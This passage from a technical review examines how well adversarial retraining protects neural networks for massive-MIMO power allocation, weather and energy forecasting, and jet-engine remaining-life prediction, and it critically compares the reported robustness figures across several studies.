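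Sanguinetti and colleagues built a small and a large network for each of two methods of precoding, which directs the signals to users. Maximum-ratio (MR) precoding is designed to strengthen each user's own signal, while M-MMSE precoding also takes interference with other users into account. The researchers compared the predicted powers with the optimal ones by the spectral efficiency each produces, which is the data rate per unit of bandwidth, in bit/s/Hz. The larger network was more accurate, with an MSE of 0.015 against 0.051 for the smaller one under MR, and 0.003 against 0.007 under M-MMSE.

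Manoj and colleagues used the same public data and two networks of this kind, with 6,981 and 202,373 weights. Their attacker falsifies the users' positions before they reach the network. Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation*, suggest spoofed satellite-navigation signals as one way to do this. The attacker tries to raise the sum of the predicted powers in a cell,

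L = ρ̂₁ + ρ̂₂ + ρ̂₃ + ρ̂₄ + ρ̂₅

and succeeds when it exceeds 500 milliwatts. Because L is the network's own output and not its squared error, the attacker does not need to know the correct powers.

The study uses FGSM and two iterated attacks, PGD and MI-FGSM. Its PGD takes 40 steps of 0.01 and starts from the true positions, so it is usually called BIM. MI-FGSM takes ten steps and adds momentum, so each step also follows the gradients of earlier steps. The budget ε limits the change to each coordinate, in metres. At ε = 0.2, a user's reported position moves by at most √2 × 0.2 = 0.28 metres, well within the normal GPS error of a couple of metres.

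The test set has 500 user layouts. The attacker targets each of the four cells separately, which gives 2,000 cases. Manoj and colleagues checked that both networks stay within the power limit on all 500 layouts before any attack, so the failure rate without an attack is zero by construction.

### Retraining on perturbed positions alone

The retraining has five steps:

1. Train a network on 329,000 clean layouts.
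2. Attack it with PGD at every training layout, and store each perturbed layout with the correct powers for the true positions.
3. Train a network on the stored samples, without the clean ones.
4. Stop when the loss on a separate set of perturbed validation samples has not fallen for a chosen number of epochs.
5. Attack the retrained network at the test layouts.

Manoj and colleagues introduce the method with the min-max objective, but the procedure is fixed-set retraining, because every stored perturbation targets the network from step 1. The attack and the training also use different losses. The attack searches for positions where the first network allots too much total power, and these may not be the positions where its errors in the individual powers are largest.

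The paper does not state how many epochs retraining took or how many must pass without improvement before it stops. Sanguinetti and colleagues set the number of epochs for the original networks by trial and error and do not report it either. The retraining paper also omits the starting weights for step 3 and the perturbation budget for the stored samples, so it is unclear whether one retrained network was tested at every budget or each budget had its own.

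The test attacks, however, were almost certainly generated anew against the retrained models. Manoj and colleagues write that they "apply the adversarial attack methods on the adversarially trained models", and they call these attacks white-box, which they define as the attacker having the weights of the model under attack. The results fit this reading. After retraining, the iterated attacks on the larger network succeeded two to five times as often as FGSM, even though the training samples came from PGD. If the tests had reused perturbations made against the original network, retraining should have blocked PGD best.

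### Success rates before and after

The table gives success rates in per cent at the larger of the two budgets tested for each type of precoding.

| Weights | Precoding | ε (metres) | Random shift, before | PGD, before | FGSM, after | MI-FGSM and PGD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,981 | M-MMSE | 0.2 | under 5 | 58 | 13 or less | 13 or less |
| 202,373 | M-MMSE | 0.2 | 18 | 91 | 8 | 20–25 |
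| 6,981 | MR | 0.3 | under 2 | 48 | under 1.5 | under 1.5 |
| 202,373 | MR | 0.3 | 15 | 96 | 3.7 | 12–18 |

The paper's introduction gives an undefended failure rate of up to 85%, but the results section reports 91% and 96%. After retraining, random shifts never made any of the four networks exceed the limit. At the smaller budgets (0.1 for M-MMSE and 0.2 for MR), no attack succeeded more than 3.5% of the time.

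In the larger network, retraining prevents 73% to 78% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed with M-MMSE and 81% to 88% with MR. In the smaller network, it prevents about 78% or more with M-MMSE and about 97% with MR. Because the failure rate without an attack is zero, these percentages can be used as the recovered share.

These rates vary between experiments. The 2021 paper by Manoj and colleagues reports the same PGD attack on undefended networks of the same design, with success rates of 63%, 46% and 90%, compared with 58%, 48% and 91% in the later paper. The rates for random shifts differed more, at 8% and 18% for the larger M-MMSE network. Differences of a few points in the table may therefore be chance, but the reductions after retraining are far larger.

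The larger network is more accurate on clean inputs but was easier to attack both before and after retraining. Manoj and colleagues find it intuitive that a network with more weights is easier to attack. However, the larger convolutional network of Lechner and colleagues was among those that performed best under heavy adversarial training. Testing the power allocation networks with FGSM alone would have missed most of their weakness, since FGSM succeeded only 8% of the time against the retrained M-MMSE network.

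Attackers without the target network's weights succeeded less often, and the size of the drop depended on which network they used to make the perturbations. At budgets up to 0.3, perturbations made on the larger network succeeded against the undefended smaller one less than 10% of the time. Perturbations made on the smaller network succeeded against the larger one about 45% of the time with MR precoding.

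Millán Santos, Manoj and colleagues (2021) showed in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Power Allocation* that an attacker does not need to know where the users are either. They calculated a single shift of the 40 coordinates from 1,500 random training layouts and added it to every test layout. The attack succeeded up to 60% of the time when the attacker had the network's weights and up to 40% without them. The paper names adversarial training and rescaling of the outputs as possible defences but does not test either. The retrained networks should resist universal shifts at the budgets in the table, because an attacker who can tailor the shift to each layout can also choose a universal one. But Millán Santos and colleagues used budgets of up to 1 metre, more than three times the largest in the table.

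### Rescaling and the loss of data rate

A base station can prevent an excessive total without any retraining, by scaling the predicted powers:

rescaled power = predicted power × (correct total ÷ predicted total)

After this step the total is always within the limit, so all the success rates in the table would fall to zero, even for the undefended networks. The formula needs the correct total, which a station in service has not calculated. But a later study, *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO* (Sahay, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), reports that the correct total always equals the limit in this data set, so the station could use the limit of 500 milliwatts.

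Rescaling corrects the total power but not how the network divides it among users. If five users should each receive 100 milliwatts and an attacked network allocates 300, 100, 100, 50 and 50, rescaling changes these to about 250, 83, 83, 42 and 42. The total is again 500 milliwatts, but one user still receives two and a half times the correct power and two others receive less than half of it.

Manoj and colleagues measured the remaining harm on the small network with MR precoding, at ε = 0.5. The attacker in this experiment tries to lower the total power, which roughly amounts to lowering the users' combined spectral efficiency. Combined spectral efficiency reached 50 bit/s/Hz in half of all cases without an attack, but in only 20% under FGSM and 18% under PGD. The median fell by about a tenth, to 45 bit/s/Hz, a much smaller drop than one would expect from the failure rates of 91% and 96%.

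With retraining and rescaling together, the loss under FGSM was only about 1 bit/s/Hz, so the recovered share is (5 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.8. Manoj and colleagues describe the gain from rescaling alone as partial and give no figure for it in the text. Their comparison shows that retraining adds something to rescaling, but it includes no case of retraining without rescaling, so it can't show how much each would achieve by itself. The two defended cases were also tested only against FGSM, and the loss under an iterated attack could be larger.

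### Why clean inputs may have lost nothing

Manoj and colleagues report no loss of performance on clean inputs after retraining, but they give no numbers, so a small loss is possible. Their result contrasts with the gesture classifier of Lechner and colleagues, which lost about 25 percentage points of clean accuracy, and with the DAVE-2 steering network, which got worse under every kind of retraining.

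One likely reason is that the correct powers hardly change within the attack's budget. In the channel model of Sanguinetti and colleagues, average signal strength is inversely proportional to distance raised to the power 3.76, and no user is closer than 35 metres to the base station. A shift of 0.42 metres, the maximum at ε = 0.3, changes the average strength by less than 5% at 35 metres and by about 1.6% at 100 metres. The original label would be nearly right even if the user had really moved, so a network can learn to ignore such shifts without losing information it needs.

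Statistical theory supports this explanation. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (2024) shows that the lowest worst-case error any method can guarantee under attack is the usual error without an attacker plus the largest change in the true function within the attack budget. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) finds a critical attack size below which the best guarantee under attack has the same order as the one without an attacker. Because an attacker may leave an input unchanged, the error under attack is never smaller than the clean error. A method that achieves the guarantee for small attacks therefore also has a low clean error. These theorems describe the best possible method, and a particular retrained network may fall short of it.

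The same flatness may explain why leaving out the clean samples did no visible harm. The two-weight network lost clean accuracy when it trained on the perturbed point alone, but it had only that point to determine both weights. The power networks have 329,000 layouts, with users spread evenly over the cells. Moving each user by a few tens of centimetres leaves the cells just as well covered, so training on the perturbed layouts is close to training on clean data.

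This explanation holds only if the budget is in metres. Engineers often normalise coordinates before training, and Sahay and colleagues do so for the same data, dividing by a standard deviation of about 145 metres. In those units, a budget of 0.2 would move a user by 41 metres instead of 28 centimetres, and the correct powers could change a lot. Manoj and colleagues describe their perturbations as centimetres in size and do not mention normalisation.

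### Larger displacements and a denoising autoencoder

Sahay and colleagues argue that adversarially trained networks remain vulnerable to larger perturbations and overfit to adversarial examples, which lowers accuracy on clean inputs. They instead leave the power network unchanged and put a denoising autoencoder in front of it. This second network compresses the 40 coordinates to 16 numbers and then reconstructs the positions. It learns to output the clean layout from both clean and PGD-perturbed layouts.

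They compared the autoencoder with the retraining method of Manoj and colleagues and with defensive distillation. One of their two power-allocation networks has the same design as the 202,373-weight network, and the other is a new, medium-sized one. Their PGD attack takes ten steps of size α without clipping. By their conversion, α = 0.01 moves a user by up to 21 metres, so α = 0.05 allows 103 metres and α = 0.10 allows 206 metres, which is most of a cell's width.

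At α = 0.10 with MR precoding, the attack pushed nearly 100% of outputs over the limit on both power networks when they had no defence, and did the same after retraining or distillation. With the autoencoder, the rate was about 10%. When the attacker had to calculate the perturbation on the smaller network and use it against the larger one, the rate was about 70% without a defence, 58% after retraining, 82% after distillation and 11% with the autoencoder.

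This is good evidence that retraining fails against very large displacements, but it does not contradict the earlier results, which concern shifts hundreds of times smaller. A reported position that is off by 206 metres reveals little about where the user is, and retraining cannot restore that information. A base station could also detect the falsification by comparing the report with its own rough estimate of the user's location. Manoj and colleagues kept ε below 0.5 partly to rule out such detection.

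The attacker in these tests does not know about the autoencoder. Sahay and colleagues calculate the perturbations on a power network without it, and they exclude an attacker with full knowledge as unrealistic for wireless systems. An attack that takes the autoencoder into account would be easy to calculate, because every layer of the autoencoder is linear and its gradient is the same at every input. Sahay and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had defeated defences of this type in computer vision. The perturbations used to test the retrained networks were probably not recalculated for those networks either, since the paper describes the perturbations for both retraining and testing as coming from the target network. If so, retraining failed at large displacements even in a test that was easier than one with recalculated attacks.

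The failure rate is also a poor measure of how much information the autoencoder preserves. The users' positions are independent, but the autoencoder can pass on at most 16 independent combinations of their coordinates, so it must discard some positional information. A cruder defence could replace every position with the centre of its cell, giving the power network the same input each time. As long as the powers for that input were within the limit, attacks would never succeed, but the allocation would no longer depend on where the users were. Sahay and colleagues do not report spectral efficiency, which would reveal such a loss.

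Their results on clean inputs do not clearly favour the autoencoder either. Their test set includes layouts that the networks handle incorrectly, so some outputs exceed the limit without any attack.

| Power network | Precoding | Over the limit, no defence (%) | Over the limit, autoencoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | M-MMSE | 5.31 | 14.57 |
| Large | M-MMSE | 9.15 | 20.64 |
| Medium | MR | 4.63 | 0.67 |
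| Large | MR | 5.97 | 2.69 |

With M-MMSE precoding, the autoencoder more than doubled the failure rate on clean layouts. The paper has no matching figures for the retrained networks. It cites a 2020 study of overfitting by Rice, Wong and Kolter for its claim that retraining harms clean accuracy. Manoj and colleagues stop training early because of a different effect, a rise in the error on perturbed test inputs, for which they cite the same study.

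Retraining took 3.10 seconds per epoch and training the autoencoder took 2.01, but Sahay and colleagues do not report how many epochs either needed. Once deployed, a retrained network is as fast as the original, whereas the autoencoder increases the time per prediction from 1.25 to 2.12 milliseconds.

### Remaking the examples for a related task

Liu and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial Training*, apply the in-loop method to a related problem, choosing the precoding itself. They want networks that keep working when radio conditions change, and do not test them against an attacker. Their perturbations therefore represent real changes in the radio channel, which also change the correct precoding.

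A weaker channel lowers the data rate even when power is allocated perfectly, so a search for the lowest rate would mostly find difficult channels rather than the network's mistakes. Liu and Yang instead search for the channel with the largest gap between the network's result and the best possible one. They use the network's own outputs to estimate how the best result changes with the channel, so they don't need to solve the optimisation problem again for each perturbed sample.

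Training starts with ordinary epochs on clean channels. Each batch is then used for one update on clean samples and T updates on perturbed ones. Each round perturbs the samples from the round before, so the perturbations can grow well beyond the size of a single step. Training takes T + 1 times as much computation as the ordinary method. Performance on unfamiliar types of channel improved by roughly 5% to 20%, although the networks had trained on only one type.

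## Forecasting models for weather, electricity use and storms

A forecasting network predicts the next value in a series from earlier values, so an attacker can mislead it by falsifying sensor or meter readings. Galib and Bashyal (2023), in *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*, retrained seven kinds of forecasting network against three attacks on five datasets. Retraining reduced error under attack in 102 of the 105 combinations, but the share of lost accuracy it recovered varied widely. Galib and Bashyal tested the retrained networks only on attacks generated before retraining, whereas Manoj and colleagues almost certainly used new ones on their power-allocation networks.

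### Seven networks, five datasets and three attacks

Four of the datasets are hourly. Three record a city's temperature, humidity and wind speed over ten years, and the fourth records electricity consumption in the eastern United States over three years. The fifth dataset gives the wind speed of tropical storms every six hours. In each case the network takes 23 consecutive values and predicts the 24th.

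The plain recurrent network (RNN), the LSTM and the GRU read the series one step at a time and carry a memory forward. The LSTM and GRU have gates that control what the memory keeps. The stacked LSTM has several LSTM layers. The convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters along the series, and the CNN-LSTM and ConvLSTM combine convolution with an LSTM.

Galib and Bashyal used FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks, with budgets between 0.1 and 0.3 and step sizes between 0.1 and 0.2. For each network and attack, they added perturbed copies of the training inputs to the originals and trained a new network on the combined set, which produced 21 retrained networks per dataset. They describe the training as min-max optimisation, in which each weight update follows an inner maximisation of one step for FGSM or five for BIM and PGD. It is unclear whether they made the perturbed samples once (fixed-set retraining),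 as the combined training set suggests, or remade them as the weights changed (the in-loop method), as the alternation of attack and update suggests.

They say they tuned the number of epochs but don't report it for the original or the retrained networks. For comparison, Mode and Hoque trained their LSTM on household electricity use for 250 epochs before attacking it.

### How much of the error retraining removed

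Each cell in the table gives the median recovered share for the seven networks, calculated from RMSE, with the lowest and highest shares in brackets.

| Dataset | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.87 (0.80 to 0.91) | 0.80 (0.57 to 0.88) | 0.70 (0.64 to 0.79) |
| Temperature | 0.86 (0.63 to 1.00) | 0.57 (0.33 to 0.75) | 0.60 (0.25 to 0.80) |
| City wind speed | 0.63 (0.43 to 1.00) | 0.38 (0.14 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.25 to 0.60) |
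| Humidity | 0.50 (0.31 to 0.60) | 0.30 (0.09 to 0.33) | 0.30 (0.17 to 0.50) |
| Storm intensity | 0.40 (0.11 to 0.56) | 0.36 (−0.08 to 0.75) | 0.33 (−0.29 to 0.59) |

Retraining could work well for an architecture on one dataset and badly on another. On electricity, FGSM raised the LSTM's RMSE from 0.03 to 0.26, and retraining brought it down to 0.06, removing 87% of the added error. On storms, FGSM raised the LSTM's RMSE from 0.21 to 0.30, and retraining reduced it to 0.29, removing 11% of the added error. Under PGD, retraining raised the storm LSTM's RMSE from 0.28 to 0.30.

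One possible reason for the difference is that the storm networks had less damage to repair. FGSM multiplied the error of the electricity networks by 7 to 14, but that of the storm networks by only 1.4 to 2.1. The storm forecasts were poor even without an attack.

Galib and Bashyal round RMSE to two decimals, which leaves some of these shares very uncertain. With unrounded errors, the LSTM's share of 0.87 on electricity could be anywhere from 0.83 to 0.91, and its 0.11 on storms anywhere from 0 to 0.22. The CNN-LSTM's RMSE on temperature is 0.04 without an attack, 0.06 under PGD and 0.05 under PGD after retraining. These figures give a share of 0.5, but the unrounded errors could give any value from 0 to 1. Rounding cannot account for the storm LSTM's failure under PGD, since a reported rise from 0.28 to 0.30 means a real rise of at least 0.01.

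The wind-speed results need more caution than the others. For the GRU, RNN, CNN and CNN-LSTM, 25 of the 28 error values in the wind-speed table are identical to those in the temperature table. A copying mistake seems more likely than a coincidence, even though the values are rounded.

The shares also give little support to two of the paper's conclusions. Galib and Bashyal find that the LSTM and GRU recover slightly better than the other networks. Averaged over all datasets and attacks, the GRU has the highest share, 0.57, but the LSTM's 0.50 is lower than those of the RNN, CNN and CNN-LSTM. All seven averages lie between 0.49 and 0.57, so the architecture made little difference. Galib and Bashyal also call PGD the hardest attack to recover from, but the average share is 0.47 for both PGD and BIM, against 0.65 for FGSM.

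### Old test attacks and weak iterated ones

Galib and Bashyal say they measured robustness on "the original perturbed testing data", so they did not test the retrained networks against new attacks designed for them.

A rough calculation for the temperature data suggests that this matters. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can raise all 23 readings by 0.1. The false series looks like a slightly warmer day, so a good forecaster should predict a 24th value about 0.1 higher. A well-chosen attack should therefore cause an error of about 0.1 or more, if the budget and the RMSE are on the same scale, which the paper does not state. The undefended networks came close to this, with an RMSE of 0.07 to 0.10 under FGSM. Retraining lowered it to 0.03 or 0.04, which is surprisingly low for a network that still follows the temperature.

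The retrained networks may have learned to recognise the stored perturbations and correct for them. FGSM makes this easier because it uses the correct value to choose the direction of the perturbation. If the original network's forecast was too high, the attack pushes it higher, so the direction can indicate that the correct value is lower. A new attack could use a different pattern.

The attacks' order of strength is also odd. On electricity, FGSM raised the LSTM's RMSE to 0.26, PGD to 0.18 and BIM to only 0.09. An iterated attack should usually do at least as much damage as a single-step attack with the same budget. Galib and Bashyal suggest that BIM is weak because it starts from the original input, but FGSM starts there too. Too few steps can't be the reason either, because five steps of 0.1 can reach the edge of any budget they used. The iterated attacks may have had smaller budgets,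 or their large steps may have overshot the worst points.

Other studies found the opposite order when they used finer steps. Mode and Hoque, for example, ran BIM for 200 steps of 0.001. The table's shares for BIM and PGD therefore probably measure recovery from weak versions of those attacks.

### Choosing the budget for training

A defender has to choose a training budget without knowing the attacker's. If the training budget is too small, the network isn't trained on the larger changes that an attacker can make, but a budget that is too large may lower the network's accuracy to protect against changes that no attacker makes.

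Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, compared three ways of setting the budget:

- Data augmentation adds training inputs perturbed at several budgets to the clean data, and trains a network on all of them.
- Layer-wise training with a fixed budget runs each iteration twice. The first run is ordinary, and the second perturbs the gradients in each layer, always using the middle of the range of budgets.
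- Layer-wise training with a random budget does the same, but draws a new budget from the range each time.

They tried each with FGSM and with BIM, on two datasets. One is the household electricity data that Mode and Hoque used, averaged by day and scaled to between 0 and 1. Without an attack, an LSTM predicted power use with an RMSE of 0.076. At budgets from 0.05 to 0.25, FGSM raised this to between 0.117 and 0.375, and BIM to between 0.129 and 0.458.

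Data augmentation worked at every budget on this dataset, with recovered shares of 0.81 to 0.95 at the smallest and largest budgets. The layer-wise methods did nearly as well at the largest budget, with shares of 0.85 to 0.93, but their shares were only 0.45 to 0.54 at the smallest.

A loss of accuracy on clean inputs probably explains the weaker result at small attack budgets. Krishan and colleagues report test errors of 0.097 to 0.101 for the layer-wise networks but don't state whether the inputs were clean. They probably were, because each error is slightly below the same network's error at the smallest attack budget. If so, layer-wise training raised the clean error by 27% to 32%, which offsets much of the gain when the attack is small.

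### When the retrained network does worse

The second dataset contains sensor readings from hard disks in data centres. The network predicts how many days a disk has left before it fails, a task similar to engine-life prediction. The readings run from 0 to 255 and the attack budgets from 3 to 11, or about 1% to 4% of the range. The table gives the RMSE under FGSM, calculated from the percentage reductions that Krishan and colleagues report. They again do not label the layer-wise figures in the first row as clean or perturbed.

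| Attack budget | Undefended | Data augmentation | Layer-wise, fixed budget of 7 | Layer-wise, random budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 | 0.142 | 0.146 |
| 3 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.142 |
| 5 | 0.168 | 0.024 | 0.118 | 0.141 |
| 7 | 0.215 | 0.027 | 0.113 | 0.140 |
| 9 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 0.113 | 0.140 |
| 11 | 0.298 | 0.048 | 0.116 | 0.140 |

At an attack budget of 3, both layer-wise networks had higher errors than the undefended one, by 0.8% for the network trained with a fixed budget and 14.7% for the one trained with a random budget. Krishan and colleagues attribute the fixed-budget network's result to its training at a budget of 7, which did not prepare it for an attack at 3. Its errors fit this explanation, since they were lowest at budgets of 7 and 9.

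However, mismatch can't be the whole explanation. The network trained with random budgets did worse than the fixed-budget one at every attack budget, even though its training range of 3 to 11 included the smallest attack. Its error hardly changed with the strength of the attack, and its accuracy seems to have settled at a mediocre level. This is better than the undefended network only when an attack pushes that network's error above 0.14.

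When training used BIM, the random budget cut the error by 70% at an attack budget of 3, compared with 5% for the fixed budget. Krishan and colleagues note that the results depend heavily on which random budgets training draws, so repeated runs would be needed to tell which method is better.

The data augmentation results on the hard disks look almost too good. Under the BIM attack, the retrained network had an RMSE of 0.013 at every budget, including zero, while the undefended network's error rose to 0.361. The recovered share is 1.9 at the smallest budget and 1.2 at the largest. Both values exceed 1 because retraining also reduced the clean error from 0.072 to 0.013.

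Some of that gain may have come from extra training rather than from the adversarial examples. The undefended network's test error ranged from 0.072 to 0.308 depending on how many cross-validation splits Krishan and colleagues used, so its training was unstable. Augmentation adds samples to each epoch, which gives the network more weight updates over the same number of epochs. A network trained for as many updates on clean data alone might also have improved. Krishan and colleagues also do not state whether they remade the test attacks against the retrained networks. They describe their figures as errors on "test set perturbed by varying" budgets, which suggests they used a single stored set.

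In *MorphStrata*, a later study that shares an author with this one, Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure at small budgets. They made many copies of a trained forecasting network, added random noise to the copies' weights and fine-tuned each copy on adversarial examples. They then averaged the forecasts of several randomly chosen copies. The noise affects all the weights in one version and only one part of each copy in the other, which is called MorphStrata.

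On hourly weather data, the undefended network had an RMSE of 0.128 under BIM with a budget of 0.1 and 0.434 with a budget of 0.5. Both ensembles had an RMSE of about 0.14 at both budgets. Under an FGSM variant, MorphStrata was worse than no defence at every budget. Its error was 0.108 at the smallest budget, compared with 0.073 for the undefended network, and 0.303 at the largest, compared with 0.159. The ensemble with noise in all its weights had a lower error than the undefended network at every budget.

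The largest improvement was on household appliance data, where BIM with a budget of 0.5 raised the undefended network's RMSE to 3.86 and MorphStrata reduced it to 0.079. But Bhardwaj and colleagues had scaled the target to between 0 and 1, so an error of 3.86 means that many forecasts were far outside that range. Limiting forecasts to between 0 and 1 would remove most of this error without retraining.

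An error that stays the same at every budget can also mean that a network largely ignores its inputs. The tables in *MorphStrata* give no clean errors and no comparison with a constant forecast, so they don't rule this out.

### Forecasters under fresh attacks

Two forecasting studies provide a stricter test. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) used in-loop training and computed the attacks on each network from that network's own weights. An LSTM predicted the power output of individual wind farms from past output and wind speed forecasts, and a CNN predicted the wind power output of all Germany from maps of forecast wind speed. In both training and testing, the attack took 100 steps and could change each wind speed by up to about 0.5 metres per second.

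In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) fine-tuned the Spacetime network, which updates a running summary of the series with linear equations. They also regenerated the perturbations during training. Their attacker keeps raising the error until one more step would set off an alarm, rather than working within a fixed budget per reading. The attack algorithm takes the forecaster as an input, so the test attacks were very probably generated anew against the fine-tuned model. The perturbations were the same size before and after fine-tuning.

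The wind-power errors in the table are RMSE as a percentage of installed capacity. The other three are mean absolute errors on separate scales.

| Forecast | Clean, before | Attacked, before | Clean, after | Attacked, after | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single wind farms | 12.90 | 15.30 | 13.24 | 14.99 | 0.13 |
| German wind power | 5.24 | 46.18 | 6.22 | 7.77 | 0.94 |
| Road traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0692 | 0.0127 | 0.0655 | 0.07 |
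| River flow | 10.62 | 12.06 | 7.35 | 10.10 | 1.36 |
| Births | 379.1 | 380.3 | 366.1 | 367.2 | 10.9 |

The German wind-power network is good evidence that in-loop training can restore most of a forecaster's accuracy under attack, though it raised the error on clean data by 19%. Heinrich and colleagues trained only against attacks that raise the error in any direction, but the training also protected against attacks that steer the forecast towards a chosen pattern, such as a steady rise or a zigzag. On their robustness scale from 0 to 1, the undefended CNN scored 0.10 or less against every targeted attack, and the retrained one scored at least 0.46. All these attacks used the same search method and budget, so the result does not show how robust the network would be against attacks with a larger budget.

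Retraining did less badly on single wind farms than the low share suggests, because a forecaster has to respond to wind speed and some error under attack is therefore unavoidable. Heinrich and colleagues calculate that a real change of 0.5 metres per second in wind speed could alter a turbine's output by up to 10% of its rated power. The attack added only 2.4 percentage points to the LSTM's error, which is within that range. It added 41 points to the CNN's error, far more than a real change of that size could explain. The CNN has many more inputs to attack, since it reads five maps of 8,500 points for each forecast hour. Retraining removed this exaggerated response, and the attack then added 1.75 points to the LSTM's clean error and 1.55 to the CNN's.

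The shares make the results for Spacetime look much stronger than they are. On births, the attack added 1.2 to the network's error before fine-tuning and 1.1 after, so the share of 10.9 comes almost entirely from a better fit to clean data. On river flow, the fine-tuned network was more accurate overall and its error under attack fell, but the amount that the attack added rose from 1.44 to 2.75. Anand and Pappas describe the lower errors under attack as genuine gains in robustness, which the river data do not support.

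Of their three datasets, the attack did serious damage only on road traffic, where fine-tuning removed just 7% of the added error. They fine-tuned on only about 1% of the data, so longer training might have removed more. A stronger attack might also have done more harm. They built another attack that needs no access to the network and only has to avoid a simpler alarm. It gave the undefended traffic forecaster an error of 0.261, nearly four times the 0.069 from PGD under the same alarm. They do not report the fine-tuned network's error under this second attack.

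### Larger forecasting models

Nobody has yet shown whether adversarial retraining works on the large pretrained models that can forecast a new series without further training. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six of these models and found all of them vulnerable to some degree. The worst case was TimesFM on solar-power data, where PGD added an average of 49 times the clean error. They left adversarial training to future work.

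Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detect, Repair and Audit* that adversarial training can require a lot of computation for large forecasting models and can overfit to known attacks. Their method leaves the forecaster unchanged. It detects falsified electricity readings and repairs them by comparing them with earlier clean readings from the same customer. The repair reduced the difference between attacked and clean inputs by up to 83%. The attacker in their tests knew how the defence worked but not its exact settings.

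*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) likewise predicts that adversarial training would be too expensive for the best AI weather models, or would make them less accurate than traditional ones. It suggests checking any forecast of extreme weather against a conventional physics-based model, but says this is not enough by itself.

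## Engine-life prediction: retraining combined with attack detection

Retraining often makes a network less accurate on clean data, as it did for the wind-power forecasts of Heinrich and colleagues. An engineer could avoid that loss by keeping two networks, the original for clean inputs and the retrained one for attacked inputs, with a detector to choose between them. Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2023), in *DODEM*, built such a system to predict how long jet engines will last. On mixtures of clean and attacked data, the full system's error was up to 64.6% lower than with ordinary training and up to 52% lower than with retraining alone. Retraining alone lowered the error on attacked samples by 40% on average but made predictions on clean samples much worse.

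### The engines and the networks

An engine's remaining useful life is the number of operating cycles left before it fails. C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated engine histories, records three operational settings and 21 sensor readings for every cycle. The training histories run until the engine fails, while the test histories stop earlier. The network has to predict how many cycles remain after that point.

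The collection has four datasets. FD001 is the simplest, with one operating condition and one fault type. FD002 has six conditions and one fault type, FD003 has one condition and two fault types, and FD004, the hardest, has six conditions and two fault types. For scale, an LSTM in *Predictive Maintenance* (2026) had an RMSE of 13.28 cycles on clean FD001 data.

Gungor and colleagues trained seven target networks. All had recurrent layers and read 80 cycles at a time. Training lasted at most 150 epochs and stopped early if the validation error did not improve for 10 epochs. Retraining added 30 epochs. They report no other retraining length, so their results can't show whether 30 epochs were too few or too many.

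The test attacks were FGSM, BIM and MI-FGSM, all with a budget of 0.1. The two iterated attacks took 100 steps of 0.001.

### Perturbed samples from a substitute network

The perturbed training samples come from a different network, the substitute, instead of from the target itself:

1. Train a convolutional network on each of the four datasets.
2. Use each of these substitutes to perturb test inputs from every dataset, and measure the error that the perturbed inputs cause in the target networks.
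3. For each target dataset, pick the most damaging substitute that trained on other data.
4. Attack that substitute with FGSM at the target's training inputs, and store perturbed samples equal in number to 1% of the training data.
5. Retrain the target networks with the stored samples for 30 epochs.

This is fixed-set retraining. A variant, double retraining, adds samples from a second substitute, the next most damaging one.

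Gungor and colleagues use substitutes trained on other data because a real attacker may not have the target's training data and because these substitutes increased the targets' errors more. On FD002, perturbations from the substitute trained on FD001 gave the target networks an average RMSE of 79.9 cycles, compared with 46.7 for the substitute trained on FD002. On FD004, the substitutes trained on FD001 and FD003 also increased errors more than the one trained on FD004.

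This result is strange because attacks usually transfer best between networks trained on the same data. Gungor and colleagues expected that pattern too, and they do not explain why they found the opposite. Scaling may be the reason. If each substitute rescaled the sensor readings to suit its own training data, the inputs could have shifted by more than the attack budget. Random noise of the same size would have been a useful control.

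It is also unclear why the defender should make training samples with a substitute network, as an attacker without access to the target would. The defender owns the target network and its data, and could make the samples against the target directly, as Manoj and colleagues did. The experiments don't include this ordinary form of retraining, so they don't show that samples from a substitute are better training material.

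In an earlier variant from the same group, described in the doctoral dissertation *Towards Intelligent, Secure, and Efficient Industrial Internet of Things*, Gungor (2023) compared the loss gradients of ten trained networks and picked the networks whose gradients were least similar to those of a convolutional network. The convolutional network was then trained on clean data plus FGSM samples generated from the chosen networks. The reported average improvement of 43% on FD002 is hard to interpret as robustness, because the test attacks were generated from the newly trained network but applied to the original, undefended networks. The improvement therefore mostly measures how poorly attacks on the defended network transfer to others.

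### Retraining without the detector

On test sets in which every sample was perturbed, retraining with one substitute lowered the RMSE by 40% on average and by up to 67%. Adding a second substitute made little difference overall, with double retraining 2% less robust than single retraining on average across the four datasets. It was 7% more robust on FD001 and 1% more robust on FD002, but 5% less robust on FD003 and 11% less robust on FD004. On clean data, both methods had clearly higher errors than ordinary training, although the increase was smaller with double retraining.

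A 40% lower error is still far from full recovery. Gungor used the same attack settings on FD002, where the attacks multiplied the errors of these seven types of network by 4.4 to 13.2. If the damage in the *DODEM* experiments was similar, a 40% reduction would be a recovered share of roughly 0.43 to 0.52, and the retrained networks would still have had 2.6 to 7.9 times their clean error.

Even this recovery was probably measured on attacks made against the networks as they were before retraining. That is the most natural reading of Gungor and colleagues' statement that they made the test perturbations against "pre-trained" target models. Their test is still a little harder than Galib and Bashyal's, because the training perturbations came from the convolutional substitutes and the test perturbations from the recurrent targets.

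The paper does not specify whether the 30 epochs included clean data. Its general description of the method adds perturbed samples to the original training set, but its account of the experiment mentions only the perturbed samples. If the networks trained only on perturbed samples, their loss of accuracy on clean data would be unsurprising, since the two-weight network had the same problem.

### The detector and the combined system

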